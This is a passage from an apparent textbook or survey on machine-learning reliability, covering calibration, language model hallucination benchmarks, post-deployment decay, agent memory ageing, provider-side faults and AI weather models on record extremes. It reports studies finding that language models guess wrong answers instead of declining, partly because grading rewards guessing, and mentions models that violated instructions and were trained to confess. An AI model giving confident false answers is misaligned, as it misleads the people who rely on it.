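Far from all the training examples, every bump is close to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each class a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away an input must be for this to happen. With ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, the confidence in every class is between 9% and 11% once the input is at least 2.64 units from the nearest training example. They wrote in 2018 that getting a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks was a very important open problem.

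### Training a network to be unsure

One proposed interim fix is to change how the network is trained. The simpler version adds noise images to the training data and penalises the network for being confident about them. Half of the noise images are real images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half have randomly chosen pixels. All of them are then blurred. The stronger version, called ACET, also searches around each noise image for the small alteration that makes the network most confident, and penalises the confidence there.

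The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. The lowest possible value is 10%. The images in every row except the first come from outside the training distribution. "Searched noise" is noise that the researchers altered to raise the network's confidence.

| Images shown to the network | Ordinary training | Noise added | ACET |
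|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| Other small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Classrooms | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Searched noise | 100% | 99% | 11% |

ACET barely affected accuracy. The error rate on the CIFAR-10 test set was 8.4%, against 8.9% with ordinary training, and on the two other datasets where the error rate rose, it rose by less than half a percentage point. ACET worked very well on noise, but it made no difference on photographs that look like the training photographs and show other things. A deployed classifier is more likely to receive such photographs than pure noise. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies to ACET, and the CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence when they multiplied noise by a typical factor of 45.

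### Calibration and discrimination

To study how far a model's confidence can be trusted, researchers need to measure it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that among all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences:

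ECE = Σ_s (n_s/N) |accuracy_s − confidence_s|,

where n_s is the number of answers in bin s and N is the total.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, as with the sepsis models. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give a simple example of calibration without discrimination. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the mistakes.

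The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. Its simplest form is the average of (p − c)², where p is the confidence in the chosen answer and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) use a version that compares the whole list of class probabilities with the right answer. They note that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a perfect prediction gets the best possible score, whereas a model can get a perfect ECE by giving every input the same uninformative percentages.

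This matters under shift. Suppose one version of the road-sign model reports 97% confidence for every sign, and another reports its true accuracy in each kind of weather, 99% on clear days and 60% in fog. Both are calibrated on the original test set, which has 5% fog. Both then go on sale in the region with 40% fog.

| | Always 97% | 99% clear, 60% fog |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, test set | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, foggy region | 14 points | 0 |
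| Brier score, test set | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Brier score, foggy region | 0.157 | 0.102 |
| AUROC, test set | 0.50 | 0.82 |

A developer who looked only at the ECE on the test set could not have told the versions apart. The second version stays calibrated in the foggy region because it distinguishes the two kinds of weather and its accuracy in each has not changed. It would not have the same protection in snow if the training data contained no snow.

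### Calibration as the shift grows

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of how reliable models' confidence remains under distribution shift. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on the test photographs after applying 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also used newsgroup messages and 37 million records of online advertisements, and simulated drift in the advertisement records by replacing a growing share of the category values at random.

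As the shift grew, accuracy fell and calibration got worse, whichever method produced the confidence. Good calibration on the ordinary test set usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on the ordinary test set and under mild distortions, but its expected calibration error rose considerably as the distortions got stronger. Developers choose the temperature to correct the average overconfidence on held-out data, and a model that makes more mistakes needs a different correction. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than the unscaled network did.

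The most reliable method was an ensemble, which averages the percentages from several networks trained from different random starting points. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. The advantage does not come from size alone, since a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the original under medium or heavy distortion. One Bayesian method, which learns a range of values for each parameter instead of a single number, did even better on heavily shifted handwritten digits, but it was the least accurate on the ordinary digits and was hard to get working on larger datasets.

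Underspecification may explain the advantage of ensembles. Copies of a network disagree more on unfamiliar photographs, and averaging their differing answers lowers the confidence. By the same reasoning, an ensemble should help little when all its members rely on the same cue, such as the background in the farm photographs.

### Language models and the facts they lack

A language model also uses softmax to choose each word fragment from a list of many thousands. The percentage for each fragment estimates how likely it is to come next in the text, not how likely the finished statement is to be true. If a model could begin the same correct answer in five ways, each opening might get only 20%. Researchers therefore often measure confidence in other ways, such as asking the model for a percentage, or asking the question several times and checking how well the answers agree.

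Several studies since 2022 have obtained well-calibrated confidence from language models, but Yona and colleagues argue that the real difficulty is discrimination, which means separating correct answers from incorrect ones. They collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Both models are old, so the range may understate what current ones can do.

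To show what such values mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. The model can reduce its error rate by withholding the answers it is least confident about, but to reach 5% it also has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28% of them, and this share drops below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95. Yona and colleagues write that developers are often unwilling to lose so many correct answers, so they release models that answer nearly everything.

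They conjecture that this limit is fundamental, and that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts in the model rather than from the model getting better at distinguishing what it has learned from what it has not. They cite studies in which longer reasoning before answering led models to make more false statements and decline to answer less often. They also cite an experiment that trained models to confess when they deliberately violated their instructions. This training did not lead the models to confess factual errors, perhaps because nothing inside them marked those answers as wrong. This evidence is indirect, and better training may still raise the AUROC.

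### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures what models do when they lack a fact. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models have no search tools, and are told to answer only if confident and that declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal product in millions of heat units per ton. The right answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

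The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as

incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Two models that each give 100 wrong answers to 1,000 questions can have different rates. If one answers 800 correctly, its rate is 100/200, or 50%. If the other answers 500 correctly, its rate is 100/500, or 20%.

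In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, also at maximum effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. These figures come from version 1.1 of the test.

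The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 has an index of 48 and gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. If the updated test keeps the original formula, that implies about 65% correct and 17% incorrect. Opus 5.5 therefore answers more questions correctly, but someone who relies on its answers without checking them would see more than three times as many false ones.

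A model can have a low rate without knowing much. Artificial Analysis also lists a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. Carbon's result is more impressive because it combines few wrong answers with many right ones. Of its answers that were either right or wrong, about 93% were right, so its discrimination may be better than that of the older models Yona and colleagues reviewed. The published figures are not enough to confirm this, because they do not include how many correct answers Carbon withheld.

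### Does grading teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the guessing to the way people grade models. The first part of the argument concerns the initial training on text, where a model learns to produce plausible statements. If nothing in the data distinguishes true statements from false ones, some of the plausible statements will be false, for ordinary statistical reasons. For example, a model may get a person's birthday wrong because one date looks much like another and the right one may appear only once in the data.

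The second part explains why later training does not remove the habit. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always at least as good. Developers who select and train models for high scores will therefore end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns

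p − k(1 − p)

on average, and it pays only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1, as in the Omniscience Index, the threshold is 50%. With k = 9 it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate public rankings, because adding a few more tests of hallucination would leave the main incentive in place.

Recent results suggest that developers can change how much a model guesses without changing much else. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. The wide range of hallucination rates among leading models also suggests this. But these results don't show that grading is the cause, since the companies' models differ in many other ways. Training the same model under two scoring rules would provide much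 stronger evidence.

Other researchers put more weight on other causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses two alternatives to the grading explanation. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be correct on every possible input. This does not explain why one model guesses more than ten times as often as another. The other is training on human approval, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

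If Yona and colleagues are right, new scoring could achieve only so much. A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to decline when it is unsure, but a model whose confidence doesn't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones will also decline many questions it would have answered correctly. They propose that a model should instead give its best answer and express its uncertainty in words that match how consistently it would repeat that answer if asked again. A user would then know to check the answer. AA-Omniscience would give no credit for this. Its grading rules reserve "not attempted" for replies that contain no answer, so a wrong answer with a warning would presumably count as incorrect. The proposal also fails to catch errors that a model repeats every time with full confidence. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to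 reduce them.

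## How performance decays after deployment

A model's parameters usually stay fixed once people start using it, so it does not wear out as a machine part does. Its answers can still get worse. Suppose a data pipeline g collects and formats the raw data x before the model f receives them. The probability of a wrong answer at time t is then

R(t) = ∫ L(y, f(g(x))) P_t(x, y) dx dy,

which is the earlier formula for the error rate with the pipeline and the date added. Four kinds of change can raise it. The world may change, which alters P_t. Engineers may change the pipeline g. The model's own answers may affect what happens next, which also alters P_t. Or the company that runs the model may replace f or the software around it. In each case the computer can still carry out the calculation and return an answer of the right form, so no error occurs.

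### When the world changes

After a concept shift, a model keeps applying the old relation, and its answers still look plausible, like the rent model's five-year-old prices. The correct answers that would reveal the problem often arrive late or not at all. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), Guo, Pfohl and colleagues measured this kind of decay in intensive care at one Boston hospital. They trained neural networks on patients admitted between 2008 and 2010 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2019. Predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator held up fairly well. The largest drop in AUROC, 0.09, was for sepsis, and the researchers did not investigate why. Among 100 patients, of whom about 11 would develop sepsis, the 2008–2010 model would miss 5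 cases instead of 4 and raise 32 false alarms instead of 25. Training on all the data from 2008 to 2016 reduced the missed cases to 3 and the false alarms to 29. Training methods that look for patterns common to all the years did no better than ordinary training on the same data.

### Does drift explain the decay?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how a model's error changes with its age, the time since it was trained. They trained four types of model on each of 32 datasets, for 128 pairs of model and dataset. The datasets covered temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the prices of 11 stocks. The models were ridge regression (a linear formula), a random forest and gradient boosting (which both combine many decision trees), and a neural network.

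For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments. A simulation picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days Δt later. The researchers then compared the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, with its value at the time of training:

E_rel = MSE(t₀ + Δt) / MSE(t₀).

A value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

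Performance degraded in 91% of the pairs, although the paper does not say how large a rise in error counted as degradation. The error grew gradually in some pairs and abruptly in others after a long period of good performance. One neural network, for example, predicted the weather accurately for about a year and then got rapidly worse. In other pairs, the typical error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad cases widened, so a developer who tracked only the median could have missed the problem.

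Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift can trigger this ageing but cannot fully explain it, and that the remedy lies in the models rather than the data. Their best evidence is that ridge regression stayed accurate on the same weather data where the neural network did not.

In that comparison, both weather models were exposed to the same changes in the data, and one was more sensitive to them. This shows that the choice of model matters, but not that a model can decay without drift. If f and g are fixed and P_t is the same as it was at training, R(t) is the same too, and only chance can make the measured error differ.

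The datasets may also have contained more drift than they appeared to. The researchers excluded any dataset with abrupt changes in the target, the quantity the model predicts. But the relation between the inputs and the target can change while the target looks the same. Suppose a clinic's waiting times depend on broken scanners in one year and on absent staff in the next. In suitable units, let the waiting time be y = x₁ + ε in the first year and y = x₂ + ε in the second, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1 and the noise ε has variance 0.25. Waiting times would look alike on a chart in both years. A model that predicts y = x₁ explains 80% of the variation in the first year, about as good as the study's models were at the start. In the second year its MSE rises from 0.25 to 2.25, so E_rel is 9.

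The study's seasonal results suggest that something like this happened. In some of the airport and clinic data, the error rose and fell on a yearly cycle, although the target showed no sign of a seasonal pattern. Vela and colleagues suggest hidden variables as a cause. They also argue that random training dates minimise the effect of drift, but each simulation still tests a model on later data than it learned from, so random dates do not avoid the effect of steady change.

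The practical part of their claim holds despite these objections. A developer cannot tell how fast a given model will decay from data drift alone, because another model on the same data may hardly decay at all.

### Which models decay fastest

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compares types of neural network more directly. Its longest dataset consists of 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1905 and 2013, which the models classify as male or female. For each year, Holzinger and Colletti trained a model on portraits from every year up to that one and tested it on every year in the collection. They defined decay as the difference between the model's average accuracy on held-out portraits from the last year of its training period and its average accuracy on all later years.

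Performance decayed fastest in convolutional networks, which detect small visual patterns anywhere in an image, and in residual networks, a deeper variety of the same design. It decayed slowest in a small multilayer perceptron, which treats the image as a plain list of numbers. It also decayed fairly slowly in networks that other developers had trained on large image collections and that Holzinger and Colletti left unchanged except for a final layer.

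The table shows five of the 21 models. The last column gives the share of its lead over random guessing (50%) that each model kept in later years.

| Model | Last training year | Later years | Decay (points) | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 68% |
| Large residual network | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 65% |
| ConvNeXt-S (pretrained) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 69% |
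| DINOv3-S (pretrained) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 63% |

The large convolutional network had the best future accuracy of the 21 models, and the top four by that measure were also the four that decayed fastest. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to convolutional networks' reliance on sharp local details, which separate the classes well in one period but go out of date as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust in use.

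That conclusion can easily mislead someone choosing a model. The small perceptron scored only 69% when new, so it had little accuracy to lose, and it lost a slightly larger share of its lead over guessing than the convolutional network did. Anyone who retrains regularly would still do better with the convolutional network. Its advantage disappears only after very long gaps without retraining, when all the models approach 50%.

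Decay in this sense also depends on how hard the data from later years is. The large convolutional network trained on portraits up to 1978 scored 85.9% on portraits from that year and 91.4% on later ones, so its decay was negative.

The results on text were less dramatic. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, decayed fastest when predicting star ratings. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had the lowest average error on future reviews and decayed at a middling rate. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained model, decayed slowest but had a higher error on future reviews than the small transformer. When sorting scientific abstracts by subject, nearly all the models lost about 3 points of AUROC. The models were small and differed in size, and Holzinger and Colletti ran no significance tests, so the broad pattern is more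 reliable than the exact ranking.

### When the data pipeline changes

A change in the data pipeline can do similar damage even when the world has not changed. Suppose a hospital laboratory switches its blood glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, so a normal reading of 90 becomes 5. The model treats the 5 as a dangerously low reading but still returns a risk score in the usual range. A type check would accept the new value, but a range check for plausible glucose values could catch it.

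A fault at Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, shows that the same bad data can crash one version of a program and silently corrupt the output of another. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection system. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), the file exceeded the software's size limit and the software failed. ilert's *Postmortem Library* adds that this happened in the newer version of the software, which returned server errors. The older version kept running but produced bot scores of zero, so websites with rules based on these scores blocked legitimate visitors. If every machine had run the older version, no crash would have drawn attention to the fault.

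### When a model's answers change later data

A model can also alter the data that developers later use to test or retrain it. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same pattern of readings, and 300 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. A sepsis model gives each patient a risk of 30%, which is above the alert threshold of 20%. Staff respond with antibiotics and prevent half the cases, so the records show 150. A new model trained on these records gives the same pattern a risk of 15% and sends no alert. Staff no longer treat patients with this pattern early, and 300 of the next 1,000 develop sepsis.

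Every record in this example is accurate, and the retrained model would score well on held-out records from the same period. Its 15% is wrong only if someone reads it as the risk without treatment. The feedback loop also distorts evaluation before anyone retrains the model. The share of alerts that end in sepsis falls from 30% to 15% because the alerts lead to treatment that prevents it, but on a dashboard the drop looks like declining model performance.

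In other cases the feedback loop removes evidence of the model's errors. If a bank uses a model to refuse loans, it never finds out which of the refused applicants would have repaid. The model's wrong refusals therefore never appear in its later training data.

### Agents with ageing memories

Something similar happens in AI agents that keep notes, because an agent's notes become part of its later input. A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions, so developers add a memory system, which may store and search whole transcripts or have the model write summaries. The agent's behaviour can then change over time even though the model's parameters stay fixed. This is separate from the loss of accuracy within a single long conversation.

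*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways such memories age and introduces AgingBench, a test to measure them. The test simulates 50 sessions with a user, about 122,000 tokens in total, in six settings such as research, travel planning and software development. A program plants facts in the conversations, along with later updates and similar facts about other people or projects. At ten checkpoints between session 8 and session 50, the program questions the agent and checks its replies against an answer key.

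Compression ageing occurs when the system shortens its notes and drops a detail that matters later. It is measured by the share of planted facts missing from memory at session 50. In interference ageing, the fact is still in memory, but similar entries make it harder for the system to retrieve. This is measured by the drop in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts still stored.

In revision ageing, the agent gives an outdated value after the value has changed. The researchers measure this as the share of changed values for which it happens. Maintenance ageing follows an operation on the agent itself. At session 30 of the main test, the researchers replaced the model that writes the memory. They then counted how many more stored facts were missing at session 50 than in an otherwise identical run without the replacement.

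The table shows six of the ten memory systems, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the model. All figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches stored transcripts) | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |
| Self-managed notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
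| Summarize | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts, but they often return an old value or someone else's. Systems that repeatedly rewrite a short memory lose facts instead. Consolidating has the lowest revision loss in the table, but that figure is artificially low because a fact missing from memory cannot count as outdated. SimpleMem did well on all four measures with this model, but its revision loss was 43% with the older GPT-4o-mini.

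Zhu and colleagues ran the same questions under three conditions to find where errors arise. In the first, the agent works normally. In the second, a perfect search finds the relevant entries in the agent's own memory. In the third, the agent receives the relevant parts of the original conversations. If accuracy were 55%, 80% and 95%, then 25 points of the loss would come from searching the memory, 15 from what the agent wrote into it, and 5 from mistakes the model makes even with the right information.

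This helps explain when a better model is worth paying for. With both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6 Luna, Naive RAG lost 37 points to interference, because a search index selects the passages the model reads. In the self-managed system, where the model writes the notes, upgrading from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6 Luna cut the compression loss from 76% to 9%. But a newer model does not always write better notes. With Consolidating, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the planted facts, while the older Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. When the researchers replaced Haiku 4.5 partway through, the share of facts still in memory was 64 points lower at the end than without the replacement.

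Users may not notice these failures. As similar facts accumulated, an agent using naive RAG and GPT-4o-mini seldom declined to answer, and more often gave another person's value. The instructions asked for only a value, which probably made declining less likely. However, the researchers also tried requests that depend on a remembered fact without asking for it, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Accuracy was lower on these requests, and most of the failed replies still looked complete. The conversations are artificial, so the percentages are better for comparing memory systems than for predicting how often an agent will fail in practice.

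### When the provider changes the model

Many companies use an API to reach a language model that runs on a provider's computers. The provider can change the model, its hidden instructions (the system prompt) or the serving software without breaking the customer's code. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) says that providers often make such changes without notice. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of the Grok chatbot on X three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other.

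In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) examined how common unannounced changes are. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published parameters. The outputs of such models can change even though customers might expect them to be especially stable, because the same parameters can give different results on different hardware or software, and a provider may run a compressed version to save money.

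A change in these probabilities does not mean that the answers got worse. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial update. The researchers also could not confirm the changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) gives a much fuller account of changes that did lower quality. Three faults in the company's serving systems overlapped that August and September.

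The longest fault began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made this misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of people using the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished the rollout to its own platforms and Google's on September 16, six weeks after the fault began, while the rollout on Amazon's platform was still under way.

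Another fault, from August 25 to September 2, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply, such as a Thai word in the middle of an answer to an English question.

The third was harder to trace. On some of Anthropic's chips, different steps in choosing the next token used different numerical precision. The steps could therefore produce different most likely tokens, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The errors depended on details such as how many requests the chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic reversed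 the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries them on a small group of users first. It says that its evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault can be too small to detect amid that noise. If 0.8% of requests go wrong and half of those produce a wrong answer, average accuracy falls by 0.4 points, while the standard error on a 1,000-question benchmark with 80% accuracy is about 1.3 points. A benchmark run on correctly configured servers would not show the routing fault. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and users' complaints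 differed so much between platforms that they did not point to a single cause.

These faults are hard to place in existing classifications. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of deployed AI systems into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration with other software, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. Bajaj expects infrastructure failures to show up within about eight hours through server errors or delays, and model drift to take from a day to several weeks. Anthropic's faults were in its infrastructure, but the servers kept returning text, so the faults took as long to find as Bajaj expects drift to take.

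Changes to the product around a model can have the same effect. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to three changes that left the API unaffected. One, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. The company reversed it on April 7 after users objected. Another, on March 26, was meant to delete old reasoning a single time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions when engineers tried to reproduce it. They fixed it on April 10.

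The last change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

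## What happens beyond the range of the training data

A model can also fail when its software and data pipeline haven't changed, because it meets a case more extreme than anything in its training data. Predicting outside the range of those data is called extrapolation, and how a model does it depends on its design. Suppose the largest flat in the rent model's training data is 150 square metres and has the highest rent, 3,000 a month. For a flat of 200 square metres, a linear formula predicts a higher rent, whether or not real rents keep rising in a straight line. A random forest averages the rents of similar flats in its training data, so it can never predict more than 3,000. Neither reports an error. It is hard to know in advance how a large neural network will extrapolate, so researchers have to test it.

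Weather forecasting suits such tests well, because records fall every year and the right answer arrives within days.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion to calculate its state a few minutes ahead, over and over. A learned forecast replaces the equations with a neural network. Developers train the network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead from its present state. To forecast further ahead, they feed the network's output back in. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned forecasts generally also depend on physics-based models for their starting conditions.

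On average, learned forecasts are now usually better than physics-based ones. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the AI model GraphCast beat HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. But the equations of motion that HRES solves still hold for a storm stronger than any on record, whereas a network has only its training examples to go on.

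### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation by removing strong storms from a model's training data. They trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, from scratch on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, with five copies of the model for each version. The first version was the full dataset. The second left out every snapshot in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all the storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three grades of the hurricane scale, and with them a quarter of the data. The third, a control, left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. The last two each left out only the strong storms of one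 ocean basin, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They then tested all 25 models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms kept Lee above 980 hPa, the pressure of a moderate Category 3 storm, for the whole five-day forecast. Across the 20 storms, its forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted the cyclone would weaken.

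Nothing in the output indicated the error. An ordinary evaluation would also have missed it, because the stripped version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The training data also included pressures below 988 hPa, because it still contained storms outside the tropics, which often reach them. Those storms did not help the model, probably because they work differently from tropical cyclones. Heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones, and their winds rise steeply as the pressure falls, while in storms at higher latitudes wind and pressure are much less closely linked.

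Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that all 13 Category 5 storms tested there would intensify, and it did about as well as the full version on 3 of them. The version trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in the North Atlantic than the version trained with no strong tropical storms at all.

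Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the limitation because they learn in a similar way, but they tested only one model and one kind of extreme. They also checked whether the stripped version had failed to learn some physical rule. Near the centre of a storm, the winds and pressures in both the stripped and full versions broke a basic physical balance about equally badly, which suggests that the missing examples were the main cause.

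### Real records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in released models. For each patch of land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke these records, finding 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can produce many records, since neighbouring patches count separately.

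GraphCast and two other AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all cases, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so a forecaster who trusted a prediction because the models agreed could have been misled.

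Several later studies dispute that conclusion, partly because of how the cases were chosen.

### Judging a forecast only on extreme days

Suppose the best possible forecast for a town on each of 1,000 summer days is a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. A forecaster who has to give a single number says 38°C, which is right on average. About 23 days exceed 40°C. Their average temperature is 40.4°C, so anyone who looks only at those days will find the forecast about 2.4°C too low on average.

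In general, the gap for days above a cutoff u is

σ φ(a) / [1 − Φ(a)], with a = (u − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the forecast's mean and standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ is the share of the curve below a. A cutoff of 40 gives 0.054/0.0228, or 2.4. A cutoff of 41 gives 3.3. The apparent error grows with the margin, although the forecast is perfect and has no cap. Meanwhile, a forecaster who said 40.4 every day would look almost faultless on the 23 hot days and be about 2.5 degrees too high on the rest. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

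Developers trained the AI models in the 2020 comparison to minimise squared error or something close to it, which pushes a forecast toward the average of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible outcome. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that errors that grow with the margin do not prove that the models fail to extrapolate.

Selection alone does not explain why HRES did better, though. If HRES were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would also be 2.4 degrees too low, on average, on the days above 40°C. Its advantage must have another source, such as better information about those days, a tendency to forecast extremes too often, or the data used as ground truth.

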